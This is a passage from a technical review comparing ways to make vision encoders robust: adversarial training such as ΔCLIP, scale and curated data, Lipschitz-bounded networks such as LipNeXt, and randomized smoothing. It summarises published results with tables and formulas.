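Training data is the most serious problem. Even without adversarial training, OpenCLIP recognises 89.6% of the cars and OpenAI's CLIP of the same size 77.9%, so some web collections are better than others for learning to recognise cars. Part of ΔCLIP's 91.7% on clean car images must therefore come from its data, though this doesn't explain why ΔCLIP loses four points under attack and FARE loses 51. The data also explains some of ΔCLIP's apparent weaknesses. ΔCLIP trails OpenAI's CLIP by 31 points on clean ImageNet-A, but OpenCLIP scores 46.5%, almost the same as ΔCLIP.

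More importantly, TeCoA and FARE trained adversarially on about 1.2 million ImageNet images, and ΔCLIP on more than a billion varied ones, so ΔCLIP's advantage could come from starting early or from more varied data. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) also starts from a finished CLIP model, but does its adversarial tuning on a million image–text pairs from LAION-400M, about as many images as in ImageNet. Adding more web pairs steadily improved the results. Late adversarial training may therefore be able to close part of the gap with better data.

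The ImageNet row favors TeCoA and FARE over ΔCLIP because their tuning data included ImageNet images, and TeCoA also used the labels. Starting adversarial training early may also matter in itself. When Wang and colleagues adversarially trained a chatbot with vision on top of ordinary CLIP, the model collapsed, but the same training on top of ΔCLIP worked.

A matched comparison would settle much of this. It would use the same architecture, image size, captioned images and loss throughout, and vary only when adversarial training begins. One encoder would train on attacked images from the first step. Others would switch to them after, say, half, 90% and 99% of an ordinary run, then continue on the same web data with the same budget. The baseline would be an encoder with no adversarial training. All the encoders would be tested against the same attacks on the same images, including satellite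 pictures and others unlike the training data.

The experimenters would have to decide whether to give every encoder the same number of images or the same amount of compute. With a three-step attack, an adversarial sample takes four passes and an ordinary one takes one. Encoders that start adversarial training early would therefore get far more compute than late starters if the number of images is equal, and see far fewer images if compute is equal. Both versions are worth running, because a researcher who wants to know whether timing matters cares about the equal-image comparison, and a developer with a fixed budget cares about the equal-compute one.

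There seems to be no published experiment of this kind at web scale, nor a 2026 successor that repeats ΔCLIP's training from scratch, although a less prominent one may exist. A smaller test would need much less compute. The AdvXL ablations trained a base-size model on ImageNet-1K with roughly one-eightieth of the compute used for AdvXL's huge web-trained model. A series of runs at that size, on captioned web images, could at least show whether the benefit of starting adversarial training early grows or shrinks as the data increases.

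## The case that scale and varied data bring robustness by themselves

CLIP, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2 were not trained against adversarial attacks, yet their encoders handle many images that an ordinary ImageNet classifier misclassifies, such as pencil sketches, paintings and photos of chairs lying on their side. Some researchers conclude that scale and varied data produce robustness without any training aimed at it.

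On this view, models are fragile because their training sets are narrow. If every kayak in the training photographs sits on water, a network can lower its loss by learning to recognise water. The shortcut stops working once the data also include kayaks on car roofs, in shop windows and in children's drawings.

### CLIP's lead, and where it came from

ImageNet classifiers had done badly for years on new pictures of familiar things. Radford and colleagues averaged results over seven natural distribution shifts and found that a ResNet-101 made five times as many mistakes on them as on ImageNet's own test images. Their zero-shot CLIP models were all much more accurate under shift than the trend among ImageNet models predicted from their ImageNet accuracy. They reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy under shift by up to 75%, though most of this advantage disappears when someone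 fits a classifier to ImageNet using CLIP's features.

CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways, any of which might have made it more robust. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested five possible causes: the number of training images, the kind of images, the captions, the text prompts used at test time, and the contrastive loss.

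Earlier work had already shown that the number of images was unlikely to be the cause. Training on a random subset of a dataset lowers a model's accuracy but leaves it on the same trend line, so its effective robustness does not change.

To test whether captions explain CLIP's robustness, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet photographs, which already had class labels. They trained one network on these captions with CLIP's loss and another on the same images with the class labels. The two networks had about the same effective robustness, far below that of OpenAI's CLIP. Starting the caption-trained network from OpenAI's trained text encoder improved its accuracy but not its effective robustness.

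They then kept a varied set of images and removed most of the language. They pretrained an encoder on 14.8 million Flickr photographs with SimCLR, a contrastive method that needs no text, and fine-tuned it as a plain classifier on the 1.7 million pictures whose text mentioned exactly one ImageNet class. The classifier reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted datasets. A CLIP model trained on all the photographs and their captions reached 37.9% and 19.9%, so the two models had about the same effective robustness.

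The other two candidates explained CLIP's robustness no better. Changing the prompts gave no more effective robustness than mixing a model's answers with random guesses, and models trained with contrastive methods on ImageNet alone had little or none. Fang and colleagues concluded that the kind of images CLIP was trained on explains nearly all of its robustness. Captions help indirectly by letting developers train on varied images that nobody has labelled.

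These models were small and had low accuracy, and not everyone agreed. *Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022) cites a result in which caption-trained models beat SimCLR when the dataset was large and the captions were descriptive and consistent. However, that result concerns transfer to new tasks rather than performance under distribution shift.

### Does web data already contain the test images?

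Varied data could help an encoder learn features general enough to work on kinds of pictures it has never seen. It could also improve test results because the training set already contains the kinds of pictures in the test.

Exact copies of test images in the training data are not the main explanation for CLIP's robustness. Radford and colleagues searched CLIP's training data for copies of images from 35 test datasets. The median overlap was 2.2%, and it rarely changed overall accuracy by more than 0.1 points. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) reports a stricter check, which removed all training images that resembled the test sets more closely than ImageNet's images do. CLIP models trained on the remaining images lost little accuracy.

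But a training set can be full of sketches without containing any of the test sketches. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024) found that at least 6.4% of the images left after that stricter check were renditions (drawings, paintings and other depictions). To remove all renditions, they labelled 19,000 web images by hand, trained classifiers to separate natural images from renditions, and kept only the images the classifiers sorted with high confidence. This left 57 million natural images, mostly photographs, and 16 million renditions.

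They then trained CLIP models from scratch on 57 million images each. The table shows percentage accuracy on test sets that they had cleaned in the same way.

| Training images | Natural test images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 44 million natural images and 13 million renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Random sample of web images | 37.0 | 39.6 |

Removing renditions, such as sketches and paintings, from CLIP's training data more than halved its accuracy on renditions but did not lower its accuracy on natural images. The relative loss was about the same whether the training set had 4 million images or 57 million. So CLIP recognizes sketches and paintings largely because it trained on millions of them.

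The case is stronger for photographs. Models trained only on natural images had the same effective robustness as models trained on the full mix when tested on three sets of photographs, including ObjectNet, which shows objects at odd angles and against odd backgrounds. But the web has plenty of photographs of objects at odd angles, and this experiment did not remove them from the training data.

The reason an encoder is robust matters for images that are rare on the web, such as scans from a new medical instrument, though it may not matter to someone who only needs the encoder to handle sketches. In the original CLIP paper, Radford and colleagues reported that CLIP got only 88% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Logistic regression on the raw pixels, a very simple method, does better. They searched CLIP's training data and found almost nothing that looked like MNIST. They described CLIP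 as relying on the hope that "all data will be effectively in-distribution", and called this assumption naive.

### How much do more images and larger models help?

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 models with training sets of 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They used six kinds of alteration:

- random changes to hue, saturation, contrast or brightness;
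- semi-transparent circles and similar patterns laid over the picture;
- a second, more varied family of geometric masks;
- objects cut out and placed on black or noisy backgrounds;
- the corruptions in ImageNet-C;
- the artistic renditions in ImageNet-R, which are separate pictures of the same classes.

Their measure is the attack success rate, the share of images that a model first gets right and then gets wrong after the alteration. They call these black-box attacks, but the alterations do not depend on the model, and nothing searches for its weak points. The best-fitting line through the 36 averages is

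$$\text{attack success (\%)} = 55.53 - 3.16\,\log_{10}(\text{number of training images})$$

The line gives a success rate of about 36% for 1.2 million images (logarithm 6.08) and about 26% for 2 billion images (logarithm 9.30). So using about 1,700 times as many images lowers the success rate by only ten percentage points.

Even that may overstate the effect of data, because models with more training images also tend to be larger. The correlation between the two was 0.59. When Zimmerli and colleagues included both in one formula, they got

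$$\text{attack success (\%)} = 137.67 - 0.46\,\log_{10}(\text{images}) - 12.53\,\log_{10}(\text{parameters})$$

By this formula, increasing the data from 1.2 million to 2 billion images at a fixed model size gains only 1.5 points, while making the model ten times larger gains 12.5 points.

The 0.46 is probably too low. Zimmerli and colleagues also tested two versions of MetaCLIP, a CLIP-style model, of the same size, one trained on 400 million images and the other on 2.5 billion. Attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time against the first and 24.3% against the second, a drop of about 3.5 points per tenfold increase in data. This is close to the slope of the first line. The 36 models differ in architecture, training method and data quality as well as in size, and a formula with two variables cannot separate the effects of all of these.

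The effect of model size has better support. *Accessing Vision Foundation Models via ImageNet-1K* (2024) gives results for three sizes of DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3. Meta distilled all three from the same large teacher using the same 142 million images. From the smallest model to the largest, accuracy rose from 81.2% to 86.3% on ImageNet, from 53.4% to 74.6% on ImageNet-R, and from 34.1% to 71.4% on the hard photographs of ImageNet-A.

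The same work introduces Proteus, a method for distilling DINOv2 using only ImageNet's 1.2 million images. Its large student reached 73.9% on ImageNet-R, nearly matching the DINOv2 model of the same size. So an encoder can get much of the benefit of varied data from its teacher, without training on the varied images.

These results do not contradict Fang and colleagues' finding that the number of images leaves effective robustness unchanged. Unlike effective robustness, the attack success rate only partly removes the effect of general accuracy. It counts only images that the model classified correctly before the attack, but a more accurate model usually classifies those images correctly by a wider margin.

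### Why DINOv2 did so well on fewer images

The largest DINOv2 model had the lowest attack success rate, at 10.3%. The formula with both variables predicts about 20% for a model of its size trained on that much data. Two SigLIP models trained on about 155 times as much data came close to that 10.3% rate.

Zimmerli and colleagues think the main reason is curation, the careful selection of training images. On their fitted lines, models trained on web-crawled data score between six and seven points higher than other models trained on the same number of images. DINOv2's images also came from the web, but Meta selected them for their similarity to existing curated datasets.

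This selection may have given DINOv2 an advantage in the test. *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the datasets used to guide the selection included ImageNet's training images. Meta removed near-duplicates of benchmark test images, but the remaining data still had many pictures like ImageNet's, and most of the altered pictures in the 36-model comparison started as ImageNet photographs. DINOv2 also needs a classifier trained on labelled images, whereas Zimmerli and colleagues tested CLIP models zero-shot. Curation may well explain much of DINOv2's result, but this comparison doesn't isolate its effect.

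Curation can also leave a model less robust to some image changes. A CLIP model trained on 2 billion images chosen by the DFN filter resisted colour changes better than both MetaCLIP models. But under the most opaque circle mask, it got 87.7% of the images wrong, compared with 83.0% and 77.3% for the MetaCLIP models. Zimmerli and colleagues suspect that the filter had removed pictures of partly hidden objects.

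They also found that additional data helped much more with artistic renditions than with corruptions such as noise and blur. They attribute this to web collections containing plenty of art but few corrupted images. This explanation fits the results of Mayilvahanan and colleagues.

### Published figures for current encoders

Siméoni and colleagues provide the most useful comparison of recent encoders. They trained a linear probe on ImageNet for each frozen encoder and tested it on distribution-shifted images, so the scores are not comparable with zero-shot results. The last column shows an error score on ImageNet-C, and the others show accuracy in per cent.

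| Encoder | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | Sketch | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet | Corruption error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 87.3 | 81.1 | 65.4 | 81.7 | 66.4 | 24.1 |
| DINOv3 | 88.4 | 91.1 | 71.3 | 86.9 | 79.0 | 19.6 |
| Web-DINO | 85.9 | 75.6 | 64.0 | 71.6 | 69.7 | 31.2 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1 | 92.2 | 71.8 | 84.6 | 78.6 | 30.0 |
| PEcore | 89.3 | 92.2 | 71.9 | 89.0 | 80.2 | 22.7 |
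| EVA-CLIP | 87.9 | 85.2 | 64.0 | 81.6 | 71.9 | 33.0 |

DINOv3 is only 1.1 points better than DINOv2 on ImageNet, but 10 points better on renditions and almost 13 on ObjectNet. It matches the caption-trained SigLIP 2 on most of the tests without using any captions, which supports Fang and colleagues' conclusion about language.

The training recipe and the choice of images evidently matter a great deal, since size alone does not explain the ranking. Web-DINO has 7 billion parameters, as many as DINOv3, and was trained on about 2 billion web images, yet it does worse than the much smaller DINOv2 on everything except ObjectNet. EVA-CLIP has 18 billion parameters and does worse than SigLIP 2, which has about 1 billion, on every accuracy test.

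It is hard to tell how much of DINOv3's gain comes from training on similar pictures. *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* notes that Meta also selected DINOv3's images by similarity, but did not list the datasets that guided the selection or document any removal of duplicates.

Some later encoder papers don't report figures of this kind. *Efficient Universal Perception Encoder* (2026) describes a smaller encoder trained on the DINOv3 dataset. It evaluates the encoder on ImageNet classification, dense tasks and use inside a language model, but not on any of the distribution-shift sets in the table.

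More data has not solved the problem of viewpoint either. *PoseBench* (2026) measures how well encoders capture the pose of an object, using a ranking score on which 1 is perfect. The score fell from 0.93 on clean template images to 0.74 on real ones for DINOv2, from 0.91 to 0.69 for DINOv3, and from 0.90 to 0.63 for CLIP. The supervised models lost more, 32% and 40% of their scores, so broad pretraining seems to help. But DINOv3 did no better than DINOv2, despite training on about twelve times as many images.

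### Ordinary edits

Changes far milder than a new viewpoint can also cause errors. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) applied nine common alterations to images, including JPEG compression, brightness changes and blur, and measured how far the embeddings from four CLIP encoders and two DINOv2 encoders moved.

Their main measure is the radius of the smallest ball that contains the embeddings of all the edited versions of an image:

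$$R(x) = \min_c \max_k \; \| f(P(x,k)) - c \|_2$$

Here f is the encoder, P(x, k) is image x edited with strength k, and c is the centre of the ball. All embeddings have length 1, so R ranges from 0, when the edit has no effect, to 1, when the embeddings spread out in all directions. For JPEG compression of ImageNet pictures, R averaged 0.038 for the large DINOv2 encoder and 0.084 for a CLIP encoder of the same size. For defocus blur, the order reversed, with 0.146 for DINOv2 and 0.108 for CLIP.

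Most of the accuracy losses were modest, although Liu and colleagues call the encoders generally non-robust. JPEG compression lowered CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet from 68.4% to 65.1%, and glass blur, the most harmful edit, lowered it to 59.0%. Averaged over the nine edits, CLIP lost about 4.5 points and the largest DINOv2 model, with a linear probe, lost about 1.9. Losses were larger on Food101, a set of food photographs, reaching 12.7 points for CLIP. These averages include both mild and strong edits, so the strongest edits must do more damage than the averages show.

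The embeddings of the larger CLIP encoders generally moved more than those of the smaller ones, while the larger DINOv2 encoder's embeddings moved less. Greater size therefore may not always help. These findings do not directly contradict the results on attack success, because an embedding can move without changing the predicted class.

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on 20,000 ImageNet pictures to give compressed and original versions similar embeddings. Compression then altered the embeddings less, and accuracy on unedited images hardly changed. CLIP's 400 million training pairs had evidently not been enough to make it robust even to JPEG compression.

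Compressing a model can undo some of the benefit of a larger dataset. Engineers often compress a model by storing its numbers with fewer bits so that it can run on a phone. Kuang and Wong (2026), in *Understanding vision transformer quantization robustness through the lens of out-of-distribution detection*, reduced small vision transformers to 4 bits and tested whether they could still flag unfamiliar images. Models pretrained on the larger ImageNet-22k lost 15.0 and 19.2 points on this test, compared with 9.5 and 12.0 for similar models trained only on ImageNet-1K. Some of the models also differed in other parts of their training, so the extra data may not be the only cause.

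### Deliberate attacks

None of the tests in this section so far used an attacker who follows the model's gradients, which Zimmerli and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation of their study. The ΔCLIP comparison showed that ordinary CLIP has zero robust accuracy against such an attacker at a budget of 4/255.

Ordinary self-supervised training might offer some protection, even if CLIP's training does not. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, 2025) compares seven self-supervised encoders with one supervised encoder, all based on ResNet-50. The attacks included some tailored to each image and universal ones, which add the same perturbation to every image. On ImageNet, the supervised model lost 55% of its accuracy on average. Five of the self-supervised models lost less, and MoCo v3 lost the least, at 46%. DINO lost the same share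 as the supervised model, and SwAV lost slightly more.

The advantage was smaller on other tasks. With frozen encoders, the self-supervised models lost 73% to 76% of their score in segmentation, compared with 78% for the supervised model. In person detection, they lost 75% to 85%, compared with 79% for the supervised model. These averages include both weak and strong attacks, so the remaining accuracy is a poor measure of worst-case performance.

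Çağatan and colleagues also tested the effect of longer training by comparing versions of SwAV and MoCo v3 saved at different points. With longer training, accuracy under image-specific attacks improved by only about one percentage point. Under universal attacks, it rose from 33% to 40% for SwAV and from 41% to 48% for MoCo v3. The longer training repeated the same images rather than adding more varied ones, but the results give little reason to expect that ordinary training will eventually protect an encoder from a determined attacker.

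Varied photographs should help less against attacks than against natural shifts. They teach an encoder about differences that occur between real pictures, but an attacker can combine tiny pixel changes in ways that no camera would produce.

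## The case for networks whose sensitivity is bounded by design

However an encoder learns to resist attacks, a better attack may still succeed. Some researchers therefore limit in advance how far any change to the pixels can move a network's output. The limit is the network's Lipschitz constant L, which satisfies

$$\|F(x) - F(x')\|_2 \le L\,\|x - x'\|_2$$

for every pair of inputs x and x′. If L is 1, two images that differ by an ℓ2 distance of 0.2 produce outputs that differ by at most 0.2. This holds for every possible attack, including ones that nobody has invented yet.

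### From a bound to a certified radius

Suppose F gives each class a score and the model picks the highest. The margin M is the gap between the winning score and the runner-up. To change the answer, an attacker has to close this gap, and the shortest way is to lower the winner by M/2 and raise the runner-up by M/2. That moves the vector of scores by

$$\sqrt{(M/2)^2 + (M/2)^2} = M/\sqrt{2}$$

A perturbation of length r moves the scores by at most L·r, so no perturbation can succeed if it is shorter than

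$$R = \frac{M}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

This is the certified radius, which is 0.21 for a margin of 0.3 and L = 1. Papers on bounded networks usually test ℓ2 budgets of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, or about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42, so this image has a guarantee only at the first. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly with a certified radius at least as large as the budget. Unlike accuracy under AutoAttack, it is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy.

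A large margin guarantees robustness only if the Lipschitz constant L is small. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) compares two networks around the same CIFAR-10 image. The margin of an ordinary ResNet-56 drops from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07, while a bounded network has a certified radius of 0.24. The paper also points out that a certificate proves only that an answer is stable, so a confidently wrong answer can be certified too.

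### Keeping every layer within bounds

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a trained network is NP-hard, so designers control each layer separately. If one layer stretches a difference by at most a factor of 2 and the next by at most 3, together they stretch it by at most 6. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives the general proof of this multiplication rule. The usual design holds every layer to exactly 1 because small excesses compound quickly. With 32 layers at 1.1 each, the bound for the whole network is about 21, and the radius in the example shrinks from 0.21 to 0.01.

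For a linear layer, the Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which its weight matrix $W$ can stretch any vector. Dividing $W$ by that factor would reduce the constant to 1, but $W$ would then shrink vectors that point in other directions. After many such layers, the differences between images would be small, and so would the margins. Orthogonal matrices avoid this because they rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length. They satisfy $W^\top W = I$, so $\|Wx\|^2 = x^\top W^\top W x = \|x\|^2$.

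Other parts of the network also affect the bound. ReLU, the common activation that replaces negative numbers with zero, stays within the bound but discards part of the signal, so many bounded networks sort values or take absolute values instead. Batch normalisation divides signals by their measured spread, which magnifies them when the spread is small. *Orthogonium* (2026), a software library for bounded networks, replaces it with layers that only centre the signal. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, which can raise the constant from 1 to 2. Averaging the input and output instead keeps the constant at 1.

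Attention, the operation that lets each patch in a vision transformer use information from the others, is much harder to bound. It computes weights from products of pairs of patch vectors, turns them into proportions with a function called softmax, and averages the patches in those proportions. Softmax has a constant of only 1/2, according to Luo and colleagues, but the input determines both the weights and the vectors they multiply. The effect of a small change therefore grows with the size of the input, and no single constant covers all inputs. Real images have limited brightness, so the sensitivity is finite in practice, but it is still too large to be useful.

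Researchers have tried replacing the dot products in attention with distances or cosine similarities, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025), a transformer language model with 145 million parameters and a Lipschitz constant below 10 reached 21% accuracy on internet text. Matching the 39.4% accuracy of an ordinary baseline raised the bound to $10^{264}$, which is too large to guarantee anything in practice. Since most current vision encoders are transformers, a developer can't simply add a tight bound to an existing training recipe.

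### LipNeXt

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built a bounded network without attention that scales past a billion parameters. Earlier bounded networks mostly had fewer than 100 million, partly because keeping the weights orthogonal took a lot of computation. Many of them converted unconstrained trainable parameters to orthogonal matrices on every pass.

LipNeXt trains the orthogonal matrices directly. An ordinary gradient step adds a correction to W, and the result is generally no longer orthogonal. LipNeXt instead multiplies W by a small rotation:

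$$W \leftarrow W\exp(A), \qquad A^\top = -A$$

The matrix exp(A) is orthogonal because its transpose is exp(−A), which is also its inverse. The product of two orthogonal matrices is orthogonal, so W stays orthogonal. Computing the exponential exactly is slow, but training steps are small, so the program uses $I + A + A^2/2$ for the smallest steps and adds more terms for larger ones. The approximation errors accumulate, so after each epoch the program replaces W with the nearest orthogonal matrix.

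The network also has to combine information from different parts of the image, which convolutions normally do by taking weighted sums of neighbouring values. Hu and colleagues prove that, when the image wraps around at its edges, a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only if its kernel has one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution can only shift the image and perhaps flip its sign.

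LipNeXt's spatial shift module moves a quarter of the channels by one position, a sixteenth in each of four directions, and leaves the rest in place. Orthogonal matrices before and after the shift mix the channels, so information spreads across the image over many layers. Without shifts, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%. Shifting every channel gave 79.0%, perhaps because the network then loses information about position.

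The table shows results for the largest models, in per cent. "Generated" means that training also used images produced by a diffusion model.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Clean | Certified at 36/255 | At 72/255 | At 108/255 | At 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 256 million | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 | – |
| CIFAR-10, generated | 512 million | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 | – |
| CIFAR-100 | 256 million | 57.4 | 44.1 | 31.9 | 22.2 | – |
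| CIFAR-100, generated | 512 million | 63.6 | 55.2 | 39.2 | 28.3 | – |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 256 million | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 | – |
| ImageNet, trained for 36/255 | 2 billion | 57.0 | 41.2 | – | – | – |
| ImageNet, trained for 1 | 2 billion | 41.0 | – | – | – | 22.4 |

The two ImageNet rows are for separate models, because training for a larger radius lowers clean accuracy. At a radius of 1, the best earlier bounded network in the comparison had 51 million parameters and 14.2% certified accuracy. LipNeXt's lead is smaller at 36/255, where BRONet, with 86 million parameters, had 37.6%, or 40.7% with generated images, which LipNeXt did not use on ImageNet.

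Scaling is probably the more important result. The billion-parameter LipNeXt takes 8.9 minutes per epoch on eight H100 GPUs, while BRONet takes 10.5 minutes with less than a tenth of the parameters. In a test on 400 ImageNet classes, making the network four times wider, and so about 16 times larger, raised certified accuracy at a radius of 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Adding layers stopped helping at around 64.

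On CIFAR, making the model larger eventually raised clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting. Training the same 256-million-parameter model with generated images raised its certified accuracy at 36/255 from 73.2% to 79.2% on CIFAR-10. Brau and colleagues cite a separate finding that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy. As with adversarial training, bigger models seem to need more data, which is a reason to try bounded networks on web-scale collections.

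### Why the guarantee can follow an encoder to a new task

The rule that makes bounded networks possible also gives them their strongest claim to lasting robustness. Suppose a developer freezes an encoder g with constant L and trains a linear output layer for a new task, with one weight vector $v_j$ per class. The gap between classes y and j can change by at most $\|v_y - v_j\|$ times the distance the embedding moves, so the answer y is safe within

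$$R = \min_{j \ne y}\; \frac{\text{score}_y - \text{score}_j}{L\,\|v_y - v_j\|}$$

The bound can be computed after one pass through the model. If the score gap to the runner-up class is 0.3, the two classes' weight vectors are 1.5 apart and the model's Lipschitz constant L is 1, an attacker needs a perturbation of size at least 0.2 to change the prediction to that class. The developer needs neither adversarial training on the new task nor access to the original training data. The same reasoning applies to any head with a known Lipschitz constant, including one that labels pixels.

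Adversarial pretraining provides no built-in bound on an encoder's sensitivity. Only testing could show that ΔCLIP would fail on satellite images. *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks* (2022) notes that even a local Lipschitz constant is intractable to compute for ordinary encoders, so bounds for them have to be based on measured shifts in the embedding.

The guaranteed radius may still be too small to be useful, though. If a bounded encoder has not learned to separate two kinds of tumour, its certificates for telling them apart will be valid, but their radii will be tiny or the predictions they certify will be wrong.

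Changing the encoder's weights can also weaken the bound. A LoRA correction BA adds its own Lipschitz constant to that of the layer it modifies, so corrections of size 0.1 in each of 32 layers could raise the overall bound to 21, as in the earlier example. If the developer fine-tuned with LipNeXt's own update rule instead, L would stay at 1 however far the weights moved.

### The price in radius and accuracy

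The certified radii are very small by the standards of adversarial training. Changing every value of a 224 by 224 image by 4/255 produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 6.1, which is about 43 times the 36/255 budget and about six times the larger budget of 1.

A perturbation of length 36/255 spread evenly over the image changes each value by less than a tenth of a brightness level on a scale of 0 to 255. A perturbation of length 1 changes each by about two thirds of a level. So even a certificate at radius 1 does not rule out an attack that raises or lowers every value by one level. It does cover changes concentrated in a few places, such as turning one value from its minimum to its maximum.

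A bounded network may be considerably more robust than its certificate guarantees. Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, attacked bounded networks and found that the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack widened as the attack budget grew. Hu and colleagues report only certified accuracy, so it is unclear how well LipNeXt would withstand attacks at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255.

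The loss of clean accuracy is also large. LipNeXt's best ImageNet score is 57.0%, while BEiT, an ordinary transformer, reaches 88.6% according to *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025). BEiT was trained on more data, but even AdvXL's adversarially trained base-size model reached 73.0% using only ImageNet data.

Massena and colleagues tested the effect of the constraint itself more cleanly by training the same segmentation architecture with and without it. On Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, the bounded version labelled 92.1% of pixels correctly and the ordinary one 94.4%. Mean intersection over union, which gives rare classes as much weight as common ones, fell from 64.6 to 51.8. The bounded network's margins were still too small for useful certificates, so for certification they used a training loss that trades accuracy for larger margins. The constraint slowed training by a factor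 of 2.4 with batches of 30 images, but by only 9% with batches of 100, because the computation needed to constrain the weights does not depend on the number of images.

Certificates can also fail because of programming errors, or because the proofs assume exact arithmetic while computers round. Brau and colleagues describe a flawed program that certified 98.42% of handwritten test digits at a radius of 1.58, although attacks within that radius succeeded more often than the certificates allowed. They add that LipNeXt trains in low precision, so whether its constant stays at 1 depends on how accurate the arithmetic is throughout.

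### Certificates from random noise

Randomized smoothing can certify an ordinary classifier without constraining its layers. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. If the top two classes have probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$ under this noise, the answer is safe within

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

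where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. With σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 90% and 10%, the radius is about 0.64. A small shift of the image barely changes the cloud of noisy copies, so it cannot change the vote much. Brau and colleagues show that this is a Lipschitz bound as well: after the conversion by $\Phi^{-1}$, each class probability has a constant of 1/σ, whatever classifier lies underneath.

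Ordinary classifiers do badly on images with this much noise. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) trained a separate network to clean each noisy copy before the classifier receives it. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used an existing diffusion model instead, since diffusion models are trained to remove this kind of noise. They cleaned each copy in a single step, which was faster and more accurate than the usual gradual process. They retrained neither the diffusion model nor the BEiT classifier.

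The cleaned images still differ slightly from real ones. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) searched for the noise that caused the most harmful cleaning errors and fine-tuned a smaller BEiT classifier on the results. The table compares these methods on ImageNet at a radius of 1, in per cent.

| Method | Clean | Certified at 1 |
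|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | 41.0 | 22.4 |
| Smoothing without a denoiser (2019) | 57.0 | 37.0 |
| *Denoised Smoothing* | 38.0 | 14.0 |
| Carlini and colleagues | 77.1 | 54.3 |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 79 | 64 |

Smoothing is clearly ahead on accuracy, although the BEiT classifiers had more training data than LipNeXt. The last row is rather uncertain because it rests on 100 test images, which gives a standard error of almost five points. Carlini and colleagues used 1,000 images, and their method certified 71.1% of them at a radius of 0.5.

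The main drawback of smoothing is the amount of computation it needs at inference. Carlini and colleagues ran 10,000 noisy copies of each ImageNet image through both models to compute its certificate, which still has a small chance of being wrong, typically set at 0.1%. LipNeXt needs one pass, and its certificate doesn't depend on random sampling. For segmentation, Massena and colleagues certified 81.8% of pixels at a radius of 0.1 in about 0.1 seconds per image. Smoothing certified 83.1% but took about a minute.

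Smoothing can also produce an encoder with bounded sensitivity. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) averages an existing encoder's embeddings over many noisy copies of the image. If each embedding has length 1, the average has a Lipschitz constant of at most about 0.8/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and an output layer on top then has a robustness guarantee, as with LipNeXt. The method can be applied to encoders that already exist, but the robustness depends on averaging whenever the encoder is used, so it does not count as built in.

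### No web-scale bounded encoder yet

Nobody appears to have used web-scale data to pretrain a general-purpose encoder with a useful built-in bound on its sensitivity. Hu and colleagues leave training on large image–text collections to future work. Nobody seems to have published a simpler test either, which would freeze a bounded encoder, add output layers for several new tasks and measure the certified accuracy on each. The mathematics guarantees that the bound carries over to new tasks, but only such a test can show whether the margins are large enough to matter.

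CLIP-style training would add two difficulties. Scaling every embedding to length 1 stretches the short ones, which can break the bound unless the encoder avoids producing them. The gaps between classes are also small. In the earlier example, an image has a similarity of 0.30 to the right text and 0.25 to a wrong one. If the two texts have a similarity of 0.7 to each other, their embeddings are about 0.77 apart, and an image encoder with L = 1 would have a certified radius of 0.05/0.77, or about 0.065. This is less than half of the smallest standard budget. Lowering the temperature would not help, because it multiplies the margin and the Lipschitz constant by the same factor. A bounded CLIP would have to learn much wider gaps between classes.

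## The case for training that imitates human vision

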